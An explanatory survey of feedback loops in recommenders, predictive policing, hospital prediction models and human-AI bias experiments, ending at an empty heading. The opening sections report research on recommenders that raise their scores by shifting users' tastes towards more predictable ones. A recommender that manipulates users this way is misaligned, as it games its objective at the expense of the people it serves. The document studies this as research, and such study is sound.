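Users' tastes are fixed in that model, but a recommender judged on accuracy can raise its score either by predicting its users better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the second possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They say a system has an incentive for any behaviour that would raise its score, even if training never finds that behaviour.

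They tested this with a simple game in which a learner chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the present round and adds one point to the next, so it raises the total score over time but never the present round's. They trained the learners on the present round's reward alone, and ordinary learners almost always defected, as intended. They then added an outer layer of training that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners then often cooperated, although each one's own training rule still counted only the present round's reward. Another learning method, Q-learning, also kept cooperating in three of five runs without any outer layer. It usually repeated its previous action, so the rounds in which it cooperated tended to include the point it had earned by cooperating the round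 before.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site where showing an article always increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike the top article use the site less. With the outer layer of training, accuracy rose sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and by more. The researchers stress that they built this drift into the site, so the experiment shows only that a change in the training method can increase it. The increase occurred only for learners that were more than 60% accurate.

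Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a short-sighted recommender, trained only on the user's next response, with one trained on long-run engagement. Their simulated users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the recommender to satisfy more easily, and users with certain tastes choose more predictably, which allows more engagement. The short-sighted recommender reached an engagement score of 5.71 and the long-term one 7.49. The researchers then scored the same choices by the tastes users had at the start. By that standard, the short-sighted recommender scored 1.99 and the long-term one −0.08, meaning that the items its users chose would have had almost no value to them originally.

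This can happen only if people's tastes respond to what they see, some tastes yield more engagement than others, and training credits a recommendation with responses that come much later. Carroll and colleagues chose their settings to meet all three conditions, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ.

Many deployed rankers optimise only the next response, which weakens the argument about incentives. Carroll and colleagues agree that recommenders have traditionally worked this way, but they describe a growing trend towards training for long-term engagement, including work at YouTube and Meta. Short-sighted systems can also change people as a side effect. In the simulation, the short-sighted recommender pushed tastes in the same direction as the long-term one, but less far. Staff at a company can also do by hand much the same job as Krueger's outer layer, by trying out several short-sighted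 rankers and keeping whichever one has the most active users after three months. When Carroll and colleagues wrote, nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

### A wrong guess that never meets a correction

Personalisation can go wrong even if tastes never change. Suppose a new user would click on 60% of cooking videos and 40% of football videos. The app shows three of each and from then on shows only the kind with the higher recorded click rate. About one such user in twenty will by chance click on none of the cooking videos and at least one of the football videos. Cooking's recorded rate is then zero while football's will always stay above zero, so the app never shows this person cooking again.

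The app's forecast for football will settle near 40%, which is correct, and the data will contain no sign of a mistake. If the app overrated a category, it would keep showing those videos and soon correct its estimate. Only an underrated category stays hidden, like the applicants whom a lender wrongly refused. Occasionally showing a cooking video at random, which engineers call exploration, would eventually reveal the error.

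Exploration is less reliable when exposure also changes what people like. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a user's interest in each item as a number that changes after every click or missed click. They call a loop degenerate if this number eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that this happens to any item the system keeps showing, under two mild conditions: interest above some level always has a chance of rising further, and interest below that level always has a chance of falling further.

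In their simulation, a recommender showed a user five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 rounds. Under four of the five methods, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. Under the fifth, which chose items at random, interests still became extreme, but much more slowly. Adding a little noise to a recommender that knew the user's interests perfectly made those interests shift faster, because the noise uncovered items with a stronger pull. Larger amounts of noise slowed the shift. So the random video that helps the cooking fan could, in this model, introduce another user to something more habit-forming.

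These results depend on interest having no natural limit. In a simpler version of the model, Jiang and colleagues show that interest settles at a fixed level if each exposure adds less to it as it grows, and eventually reduces it. Boredom would have that effect and create a balancing loop.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied narrowing across a whole community by simulating 100 users with fixed tastes. They measured how far similar users chose the same items, compared with their choices under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes. Recommenders that trained only once made users slightly too alike, and the effect faded. Those that retrained every round made users increasingly alike without a matching gain in the benefit they got from the items. Users who lost the most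 benefit tended to be those whose choices had converged most.

Part of the difference may come from the amount of initial data, because the recommenders that trained once had 50 rounds of data from before any recommendations, while the others had only ten.

### Restaurants that drop out of the data

Most tests of recommenders leave out retraining. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* cites a survey in which 115 of 127 studies used past data and never updated the model. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) compared such a test with three simulated years of weekly retraining in metropolitan Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago.

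The researchers took the daily schedules of 8,000 residents in Chicago and 4,000 in each of the other areas from phone location records for 2016 and 2017. Equal numbers of residents came from four income groups, based on the typical income of their neighbourhood. For every trip to eat out, the recommender listed up to 20 places within a realistic distance that still had room, and the resident went to one of them. Each week they retrained the recommender on the last four months of visits. A place with no visits in that time dropped out of the recommendations.

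In the last six months of the simulation, between 21% and 71% of venues had gone three months without a visit from any simulated resident, depending on the area and the algorithm. When the researchers trained each algorithm only once, the range was 5% to 30%. In every case, retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the unvisited venues. Weng and colleagues call this "venue disappearance", but the simulation does not model closures, and it covers only a small part of each area's population. Some little-used venues would go three months without a visit anyway, so the effect of retraining is more informative than the raw share.

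The study also measured the income mix of the people each resident shared these places with. The score is the sum of the gaps between each of the four income groups' shares and 25%, multiplied by two thirds. It is 0 for an even mix and 1 for someone who meets only one group. A split of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% gives 0.27. The table shows the Boston results. Accuracy in the table is a ranking score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the place a person actually visited is nearer the top of the list.

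| What the algorithm recommends | Accuracy on past visits | Income segregation | Venues left unvisited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the person visits most | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% |
| Places similar to those the person has visited | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% |
| Places that similar people visit | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% |
| Places that people in general go to next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% |
| No recommender (real visits) | – | 0.291 | – |

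In all four areas, the more accurate an algorithm was, the more segregated it left people. The most accurate one sends people back to the places they usually visit. It predicts well because people tend to repeat their habits, but following its recommendations strengthens those habits and leaves people 15% to 21% more segregated than they are in reality. In Boston, segregation among residents of the poorest neighbourhoods, already the highest of any group, rose from 0.360 to 0.413.

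Algorithms that rely on other people's visits are better at mixing people of different incomes, but they can send everyone to the same few places. The algorithm based on visits by similar people left the most venues unvisited in every area. The losses were greatest in neighbourhoods that already had little activity, and somewhat greater in poorer ones.

Weng and colleagues then tested a way of re-ranking the list, which they call tail-boost. Each place gets a new score:

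new score = (1 − λ) × algorithm's score + λ × bonus

The bonus is 1/log(2 + n), where n is the number of residents who visited in the last four months, and both parts are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A higher λ helps little-known places more but makes predictions of past visits less accurate. In Boston, the researchers chose the highest λ they tried that reduced an algorithm's accuracy by no more than 15%. The share of unvisited venues fell by 54% to 75%. Segregation fell by 4% to 14% under three algorithms and rose by 1% under the fourth. A personalised method, which matched each list to the person's past share of less popular places, had little effect because that share was already small. A company that judged tail-boost by accuracy on past visits would see the lost accuracy but not the falls in unvisited venues and segregation.

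The main runs assume that residents follow the recommender on every food trip. Residents who ignored it would go to the places they actually visited, which would keep more places in the data, so the losses would presumably be smaller with realistic use. When residents followed only a quarter to three quarters of the recommendations, the algorithms still ranked in the same order for segregation in Boston. The evidence for tail-boost is weaker, since each figure comes from a single run in one area. The algorithms are also fairly simple, and Weng and colleagues left chatbots that suggest restaurants for later work.

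Such results may not hold in other settings. In an earlier simulation of venue recommendations, Mauro (2025) found that individuals' visits became more varied while visits overall concentrated on popular places. Weng and colleagues cite a field experiment on Spotify that found the reverse.

### A social network of chatbots

The simulated diners follow simple numerical rules, which would not be enough to model an argument about politics. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) therefore used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate 500 users of a small social network. Each user's profile was based on a respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, users could post about news headlines, repost, and follow one another.

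Users overwhelmingly followed members of their own party. The top tenth of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users got slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and reposts (0.09). Larooij and Törnberg attribute these patterns to a loop in which reposts expose users to new accounts, users follow some of them, and those follows determine what they see next.

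They then tried six changes to the network, in a more extreme form than a real platform would be likely to accept.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Show posts from unfollowed users in order of time | Attention much more equal, but more partisan users gained a larger advantage |
| Give less prominence to widely reposted posts | Attention somewhat more equal, no measurable effect on party sorting |
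| Promote posts from the other party | Little effect |
| Promote posts that score well for empathy and reasoning | Smaller advantage for partisan users and slightly more follows across parties, but less equal attention |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Slightly more following and reposting, little other effect |
| Hide users' biographies | Little effect |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the basic design of social media, since they appeared without recommendation algorithms. But a simple engagement-based recommender filled half of each user's original feed with widely reposted posts from people the user did not follow. Ordering those posts by time cut the largest following from 203 users to 56, so ranking by popularity explains much of the unequal attention in this network. Their conclusion is better supported for party sorting, which the time-ordered feed did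 not reduce.

Such agents are also doubtful stand-ins for people. A chatbot playing a committed Republican or Democrat may reproduce a stereotype, and since one model plays all 500 users, its quirks do not average out. Larooij and Törnberg got similar basic patterns from two other language models, but those models could share the same stereotypes. They call their agents black boxes with a risk of built-in bias, and do not regard the findings as definitive. Tangermann (2025) reports in *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* that Törnberg also said using AI is not a "perfect solution".

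*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a test of three ways to increase engagement with verified news, using 13,835 chatbot agents over 20 steps. The researchers could compare one of these, adding news posts to the feed, with a similar study of human users. The effects were in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. This supports using agents to predict how people respond to a change in their feed. It does not show that agents choose whom to follow as people do, and the loop in Larooij and Törnberg's network depends on those choices.

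## Simulations with police and hospital records

Researchers can also start a simulation from the records of a real police force or hospital. This is more realistic than an invented platform, but they still have to make assumptions about what the records leave out, such as unreported crimes or how a patient would have done under a different treatment.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Much of the research on bias in predictive policing goes back to *To predict and serve?* (2016), in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records from Oakland, California. To check the records against an independent estimate of drug crime, they built a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's census figures. They combined it with a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid laid over the city.

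Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it marked each square for extra policing. Black residents would have faced extra policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

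That result is copied bias, because the predictions had no effect on the records. To add a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which recorded crime rose by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police. Predicted crime in those places then rose further and further above predicted crime elsewhere. They assumed the 20% figure rather than measuring it, though they thought it plausible that officers under pressure to make arrests would find more crime where they spent more time.

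Lum and Isaac acknowledge that their estimate of drug use has weaknesses too, because national survey rates may not fit Oakland exactly and some people hide their drug use when surveyed. Selling may also be concentrated in fewer places than use. These problems seem unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference, though they make its exact size uncertain. According to *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* from HRDAG, Lum and Isaac's research group, the police data included reports of drug crime that led to no arrest, as well as arrests.

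The study tested an algorithm but did not examine how a police force used it. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, points out that the study involved no actual predictions, and that independent studies are rare because the companies have not released their raw data. PredPol has defended its software by saying that it uses no information about race. In the Oakland simulation, however, the locations of past crimes were enough to reproduce the racial pattern in the records.

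### Predictive policing against hot spots in Baltimore

Police also concentrate patrols without such software. In hot-spot policing, they use simple statistics to find the areas that have had the most crime recently and send officers there. A fair test of predictive policing should therefore compare it with this older practice, as Semsar, Waters and colleagues did in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, published in February 2026.

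The researchers simulated PredPol and two versions of hot-spot policing in Baltimore. Both hot-spot versions used kernel density estimation, which places a small, smooth hill on the map at each recorded crime and adds the hills together. One version used only the past month's crimes, as hot-spot policing often does, and the other used a year or more of data, as PredPol does. PredPol's model, which resembles those used for earthquakes, also gives more weight to recent crimes.

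Each simulation ran for 300 days from 1 January 2019. On the first day, the program placed officers using all the crimes in the city's records since January 2018. After that, a crime entered the data only if an officer found it or somebody reported it. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of finding each crime there, so the chance that at least one of k officers found it was 1 − 0.5^k, or 75% for two officers. The researchers tried eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and residents reporting either no crimes or 40% of them, a figure based on national reporting rates. They ran each setting 20 times and averaged the results.

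The researchers measured accuracy as the share of crimes that officers found. They measured racial fairness by the gap between Black and White neighbourhoods, both in their average share of officers and in that share relative to their share of crime. They also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly officers were spread across individual neighbourhoods. It is 0 when every neighbourhood gets the same share of officers and approaches 1 when one neighbourhood gets them all.

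Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate system in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest racial gap in the share of officers in five settings, and the smallest racial gap in officers relative to crime in six. One-month hot-spot policing was the least accurate in six settings and the most uneven across neighbourhoods in all eight. Long-term hot-spot policing usually had the largest racial gaps.

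PredPol looks worse when judged by how its fairness changed over time. The table shows in how many of the eight settings each problem grew during the simulation.

| Problem | PredPol | One-month hot spots | Long-term hot spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness across neighbourhoods, by number of officers | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

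Results also tended to change fastest under PredPol, but in five settings the racial gap in the share of officers changed fastest under one-month hot-spot policing. By the last day, long-term hot-spot policing was the most accurate in six settings. Semsar and colleagues therefore warn that a longer simulation might change the ranking.

In some settings the racial gap shrank, and in each of these the patrols were moving away from the group that had more police at the start. Suppose the average share of officers is initially five percentage points higher in Black neighbourhoods, and this gap falls by one point a month. It closes after five months, but if the shift continues, a gap then opens in the other direction. If a study stopped after four months, the system would appear to be getting fairer. Semsar and colleagues suggest that seasonal changes in crime could also make bias fall and rise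 again.

The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the system used. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but with records of all crimes they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings. A neighbourhood counted as over-policed if its share of officers exceeded its share of crime. In the runs that used all crimes, eight of the ten neighbourhoods that PredPol most often over-policed were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most simulations.

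It is hard to tell how much of the change over time came from the feedback loop. Officers' discoveries entered the data in all eight settings, so there was no version without the loop for comparison. The real pattern of crime also changed during those months, and the new data were less complete than the records used on the first day. A 2022 study by Chapman and colleagues, which Semsar and colleagues describe, did compare results with and without feedback. It spread imaginary crimes at random over a map and sent police to the ten areas that PredPol ranked highest. Clear hot spots had formed after 48 days with feedback, but none formed without it. Semsar and colleagues note that the limit of ten areas may have helped create the hot spots.

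The 50% chance of detection probably makes the loop too strong for many types of crime. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police at the scene make only about 6%. Drug offences often have no victim who would call the police, so a loop driven by patrols should be stronger for them. The Pittsburgh field experiment in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) used data on serious offences whose reporting depends less on whether police are nearby.

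### What the Los Angeles trial measured

*Does predictive policing lead to biased arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), as summarised by Semsar and colleagues, analyses actual arrests from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. On some days, chosen at random, an algorithm of the type PredPol uses picked 20 hot spots for patrols, and on the others human analysts picked them. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm, but the random choice of days is a strength of the design. The trial is better evidence than any simulation on whether replacing analysts with this algorithm immediately changes who gets arrested.

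The trial cannot show whether a feedback loop develops over months or years. Crimes recorded on algorithm days presumably went into the same police records that analysts used later, so a loop would have affected both algorithm days and analyst days. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but 60% of the records come from area A. If the analysts and the algorithm both send 60% of patrols there, the trial shows no difference between them. If those patrols then raise A's share of the records to 65%, both may send 65% of patrols there the next time, and the trial again shows no difference. To detect a loop, researchers would have to assign some districts to the algorithm and others to analysts for a long time, keep their records separate, and track where the patrols went.

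The comparison is also weak evidence of how biased either method is, because the analysts may have been biased themselves. It could find no difference if both methods were fair or if both were equally unfair.

### When residents report crime unequally

In the urn model, residents' reports kept patrols close to the right shares as long as people in both areas reported crime equally well. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) examines what happens when reporting rates differ. According to Semsar and colleagues, the study simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using each district's victimisation rate to generate the true crimes and its reporting rate to determine which of them reached the police. Districts with low reporting rates received too few predicted hot spots under both a simple moving average and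 a model similar to PredPol.

If two districts each have 100 crimes, and residents report 60% of them in one and 20% in the other, the software receives 60 records from the first and 20 from the second. A system that divides patrols in proportion to records would send three quarters of its patrols to the first district. Such a system copies the bias in reporting, but the simulation had no feedback loop because it did not include patrols or the crimes they discover. The Baltimore simulation included patrols but used the same reporting rate everywhere, so neither study shows how unequal reporting and a feedback loop combine.

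Police records are unequal both because some people are unwilling to call the police and because officers decide which complaints to record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* cites research on Kensington, where police were likely to accept complaints from middle-class residents but tended to reject those from white working-class residents. Racially mixed communities were less willing to report crime.

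### Two opposite errors in medicine

A hospital's predictions can change what happens to patients, as well as which events the hospital records. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of death. Doctors respond with extra treatment, and only 20 die. The warning was correct, but in the records the model appears to have predicted twice the true risk. If the hospital retrains on those records, the new model will give such patients a risk of 20%, and doctors may stop the extra treatment. If they do, this balancing loop will cause 20 more deaths in every 100 patients until another round of retraining restores the warning.

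The opposite error occurs when a prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and the doctors switch the patient to palliative care, which relieves suffering without trying to cure the illness. If the patient dies as a result, the prediction looks correct, and the hospital may train the next model on that death. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025), a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, describes both errors and recommends that models account for the effects of treatment.

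Developers face this problem in practice. In Scotland, family doctors can see a score that predicts each patient's risk of emergency admission to hospital, and they may act to reduce that risk. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that this makes a new version harder to build, because the records used to build it may reflect doctors' responses to the old one.

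### Models that treatment makes less accurate

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate the use of prediction models. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) within five days of admission, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The researchers varied how often doctors followed the models and how well the resulting treatment worked.

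They set each model to catch 90% of the patients who would have the bad outcome, then measured its specificity, the share of other patients for whom it correctly gave no warning. After a single round of retraining, the mortality model's specificity fell by between 9% and 39%, depending on the assumptions. For example, among 1,000 patients of whom 900 would survive, a fall in specificity from 80% to 60% would double false alarms from 180 to 360.

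One model can also spoil the data for another. When Vaid and colleagues introduced a model for kidney injury and then trained a new mortality model, the mortality model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower. This is probably because doctors who act on kidney warnings save some patients whose test results would otherwise have predicted death, so the new model underestimates how dangerous those results are. When the simulated hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital could therefore make a model less accurate by introducing a different one, even if it never retrains the first.

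### Models that withheld treatment makes look right

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, studied the opposite error. They used records from 31,269 intensive-care stays at the same Boston hospital as in the study by Vaid and colleagues. About 10% of the patients died. If the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctor trusted it, the program changed the patient's record from "survived" to "died" before the model's next update. If the model missed a death, the program left the record unchanged, because the researchers assumed that the patient would die even with treatment.

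They first set the model's false positive rate, the share of survivors for whom it wrongly predicts death, at 20%. When doctors fully trusted the model, this rate kept rising over about 50 updates. A common measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), stayed stable. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. It depends only on the order of the patients, so it does not change if the model raises everyone's risk without altering that order. (AUC is not always blind to the loop, however. When the researchers updated a different type of model year by year, feedback did lower its AUC, and a model they never updated did better.)

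Full trust is an extreme assumption. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die, and a false positive rate of 20% among the 900 survivors means 180 wrong predictions of death. If all 180 die, recorded deaths rise from 100 to 280 in the first round, which a hospital would surely notice. But the hospital could not find the error by comparing predictions with outcomes, because every false alarm would appear in the records as a correct prediction. Adam and colleagues could measure the rising false positive rate only because they had set aside a group of patients whose records the simulated doctors never changed.

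The damage was much smaller when doctors were sceptical of the model. The false positive rate rose fastest when each update used only the latest batch of data, and more slowly when it also used the original data. Training only on the past year's data was among the worst methods, although earlier researchers had recommended it for keeping up with changes at the same hospital. Discarding old records also made the urn model drift much faster.

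A model used to withhold treatment can do harm even if it is never retrained. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and reserves the treatment for those with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

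A hypothetical example shows why the model then looks better. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy has no effect on slow-growing tumours.

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, yet the AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated that it can rise by more than 0.1 in harmful cases, without assuming extreme treatment effects. Doctors do sometimes use predictions to decide whom not to treat. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile.

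A rise in AUC is not always a bad sign either. Its meaning depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

| Before the model | With the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone got treatment | Only patients with the best outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody got treatment | Only patients with the best outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone got treatment | Only patients at highest risk | Benefit | Harm |
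| Nobody got treatment | Only patients at highest risk | Harm | Benefit |

The last row includes correct warnings that look false because treatment succeeded. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC had fallen would lose a tool that saved lives.

Hospitals could also check whether the model is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 40% chance happen 40% of the time. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do, so the check reveals a change. However, a model that saves lives also fails this check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to the outcome it predicts. If the hospital retrained the radiotherapy model, the new version would predict 20% survival and pass the check, and the case for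 withholding treatment would look even stronger.

These results assume that there are only two groups of patients, that doctors previously treated either all patients or none, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The table is therefore a poor guide for a hospital where doctors already used their own judgement. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

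### How far the missing facts matter

The Baltimore simulation treats the city's crime records as a complete list of crimes, and some of its findings depend on this assumption. A neighbourhood with 10% of recorded crime and 12% of the officers, for example, would count as over-policed. But if its residents report crime less often than others do, its true share of crime could be 15%, which would make it under-policed. The finding that some White neighbourhoods received too many officers is therefore relative to recorded crime. Better analysis of the same records cannot fully solve this problem. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) presents a way to find areas whose reporting pattern differs from that of similar areas, but cautions that this difference is not an estimate of missing crime.

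Hospital records are more reliable about who died, but they cannot show what would have happened to a patient under different treatment. Adam and colleagues assume that a patient who survived with treatment would always have died without it. If only half of such patients would have died, a hospital where doctors always followed the model would produce as many false records as one where doctors followed it half the time and all such patients would have died without treatment. Researchers cannot tell from the records which of these is closer to the truth.

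A simulation is more convincing when its result holds across many such assumptions. Retraining made the mortality model less specific across the range of assumptions that Vaid and colleagues tried, so the drop in specificity is more certain than its size. PredPol's lead in average accuracy held in seven of the eight Baltimore settings, although all eight shared the same assumptions about recorded crime and detection. The racial direction of the bias is much less certain, because it could reverse within one city when the researchers changed the type of crime. Oakland's result is therefore a poor guide to Baltimore's, and Semsar and colleagues recommend that each city run its own simulation before adopting such a system.

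## Experiments on people who use algorithms

The simulations of patients, diners and social media users had to assume how people respond to an algorithm, but experiments can measure their responses. In the laboratory, researchers can follow an error from people to an AI and back to other people. Experiments on real platforms give them less control, but involve people's own feeds and political opinions.

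### A slight bias that an AI made larger

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main one, 50 people saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. "More sad" was the right answer for exactly half of the sets, but participants chose it 53.1% of the time. Much of this bias came from inexperience, since the figure fell from 56.7% in the first block of trials to 51.9% in the rest.

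The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65.3% of 300 new sets as "more sad". The same kind of network had almost no bias when they trained it on the correct answers, so the extra bias came from learning from people.

The network enlarged the bias because the participants' answers were noisy as well as slightly biased. Participants were right only 63% of the time, so in many cases the faces didn't predict the answer well. Suppose the answers were unrelated to the faces, but 53% of them were "more sad". A network that answered "more sad" at random 53% of the time would match 50.2% of them, while one that always answered "more sad" would match 53%. Training for accuracy therefore favours always answering "more sad", and a network trained on such answers did so. When Glickman and Sharot instead trained the network on the correct answers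 with 3% of them switched, its bias stayed at three percentage points.

Next, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more. After each answer they saw the AI's answer and could change their own, which they did in about a third of disagreements. Their first answers to each set, given before they saw the AI's, also shifted toward "more sad", from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. By the end, they had picked up about three quarters of the AI's bias.

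For comparison, the researchers built a chain made only of people. Fifty participants took the network's place, studying the first group's answers and then judging new sets. Their bias did not differ significantly from the first group's. Another 50 people saw this second group's answers. Two further groups of 50 saw falsely labelled answers, one group seeing the AI's and the other seeing the people's.

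| Whose answers participants saw | What the researchers told them | Rise in "more sad" answers (percentage points) | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 32.7% |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 31.8% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 (not significant) | 11.3% |

When people thought advice came from an AI, they were about as ready to change their answers whether it really came from an AI or from other people. The AI's larger bias also mattered, because participants learned some of it even when they thought the advice came from a person. The human-only chain is weak evidence that people resist each other's biases, because the human partners had much less bias to pass on.

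### Accurate advice and biased pictures

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going right. They worked with three programs. One was always correct, one gave answers about 25 percentage points too high, and one made random errors. People gave each estimate before seeing the program's answer, so they could not copy it. Working with the biased program raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, while working with the correct one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An accurate system can therefore improve people's own judgement, and if their later answers became training data, the feedback loop could be helpful.

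Participants believed that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot measured the two effects as equal. This is a reason to doubt that users will notice a biased system and discount its advice.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Of the pictures it produced for "financial manager", 85% showed White men. The experiment's 100 participants chose which of six people, of different races and genders, was most likely to be a financial manager. After one group saw generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, the share of its choices that were White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

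Glickman and Sharot repeated several of these results. In the dots task, bias reached 5.0 points among 50 new people who used only the biased program, and average error fell by 3.6 points among 50 others who used only the accurate one. They also replicated the image result with a slightly different task. Because the same researchers ran these repetitions with a shared method, the repetitions are better evidence against a chance result than against a flaw in the method.

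The main experiment also did not complete the feedback loop, because nobody trained a second network on the last group's answers. Those answers were more biased than the first group's (56.3% against 53.1%), so a second network might well have been more biased than the first, but the experiment does not show by how much or whether the bias would eventually level off. Glickman and Sharot also do not establish how long the learned bias lasts once people stop seeing the AI's answers.

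### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer field experiment on the social network X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited American users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. X lets users choose between "For you", an algorithmic feed that ranks posts and adds some from accounts they do not follow, and "Following", which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Working without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

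Before the experiment, 1,206 of these people had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off. The table compares those who switched with similar people who kept their earlier feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (percentage points) | Algorithm switched off (percentage points) |
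|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed any political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

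Every effect in the first column except the last (P = 0.061) is statistically significant at the 5% level, while none in the second column is. The sizes of the effects are uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for policy priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization (hostility towards the other party).

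The study was probably large enough to detect an effect of switching the algorithm off, because the group that did so was three times as large as the group that switched it on. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Switching it off moved the index 0.02 in the same direction, and the reported P value implies a 95% range of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal would have been −0.12, well outside that range.

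### Accounts that stay after the algorithm goes

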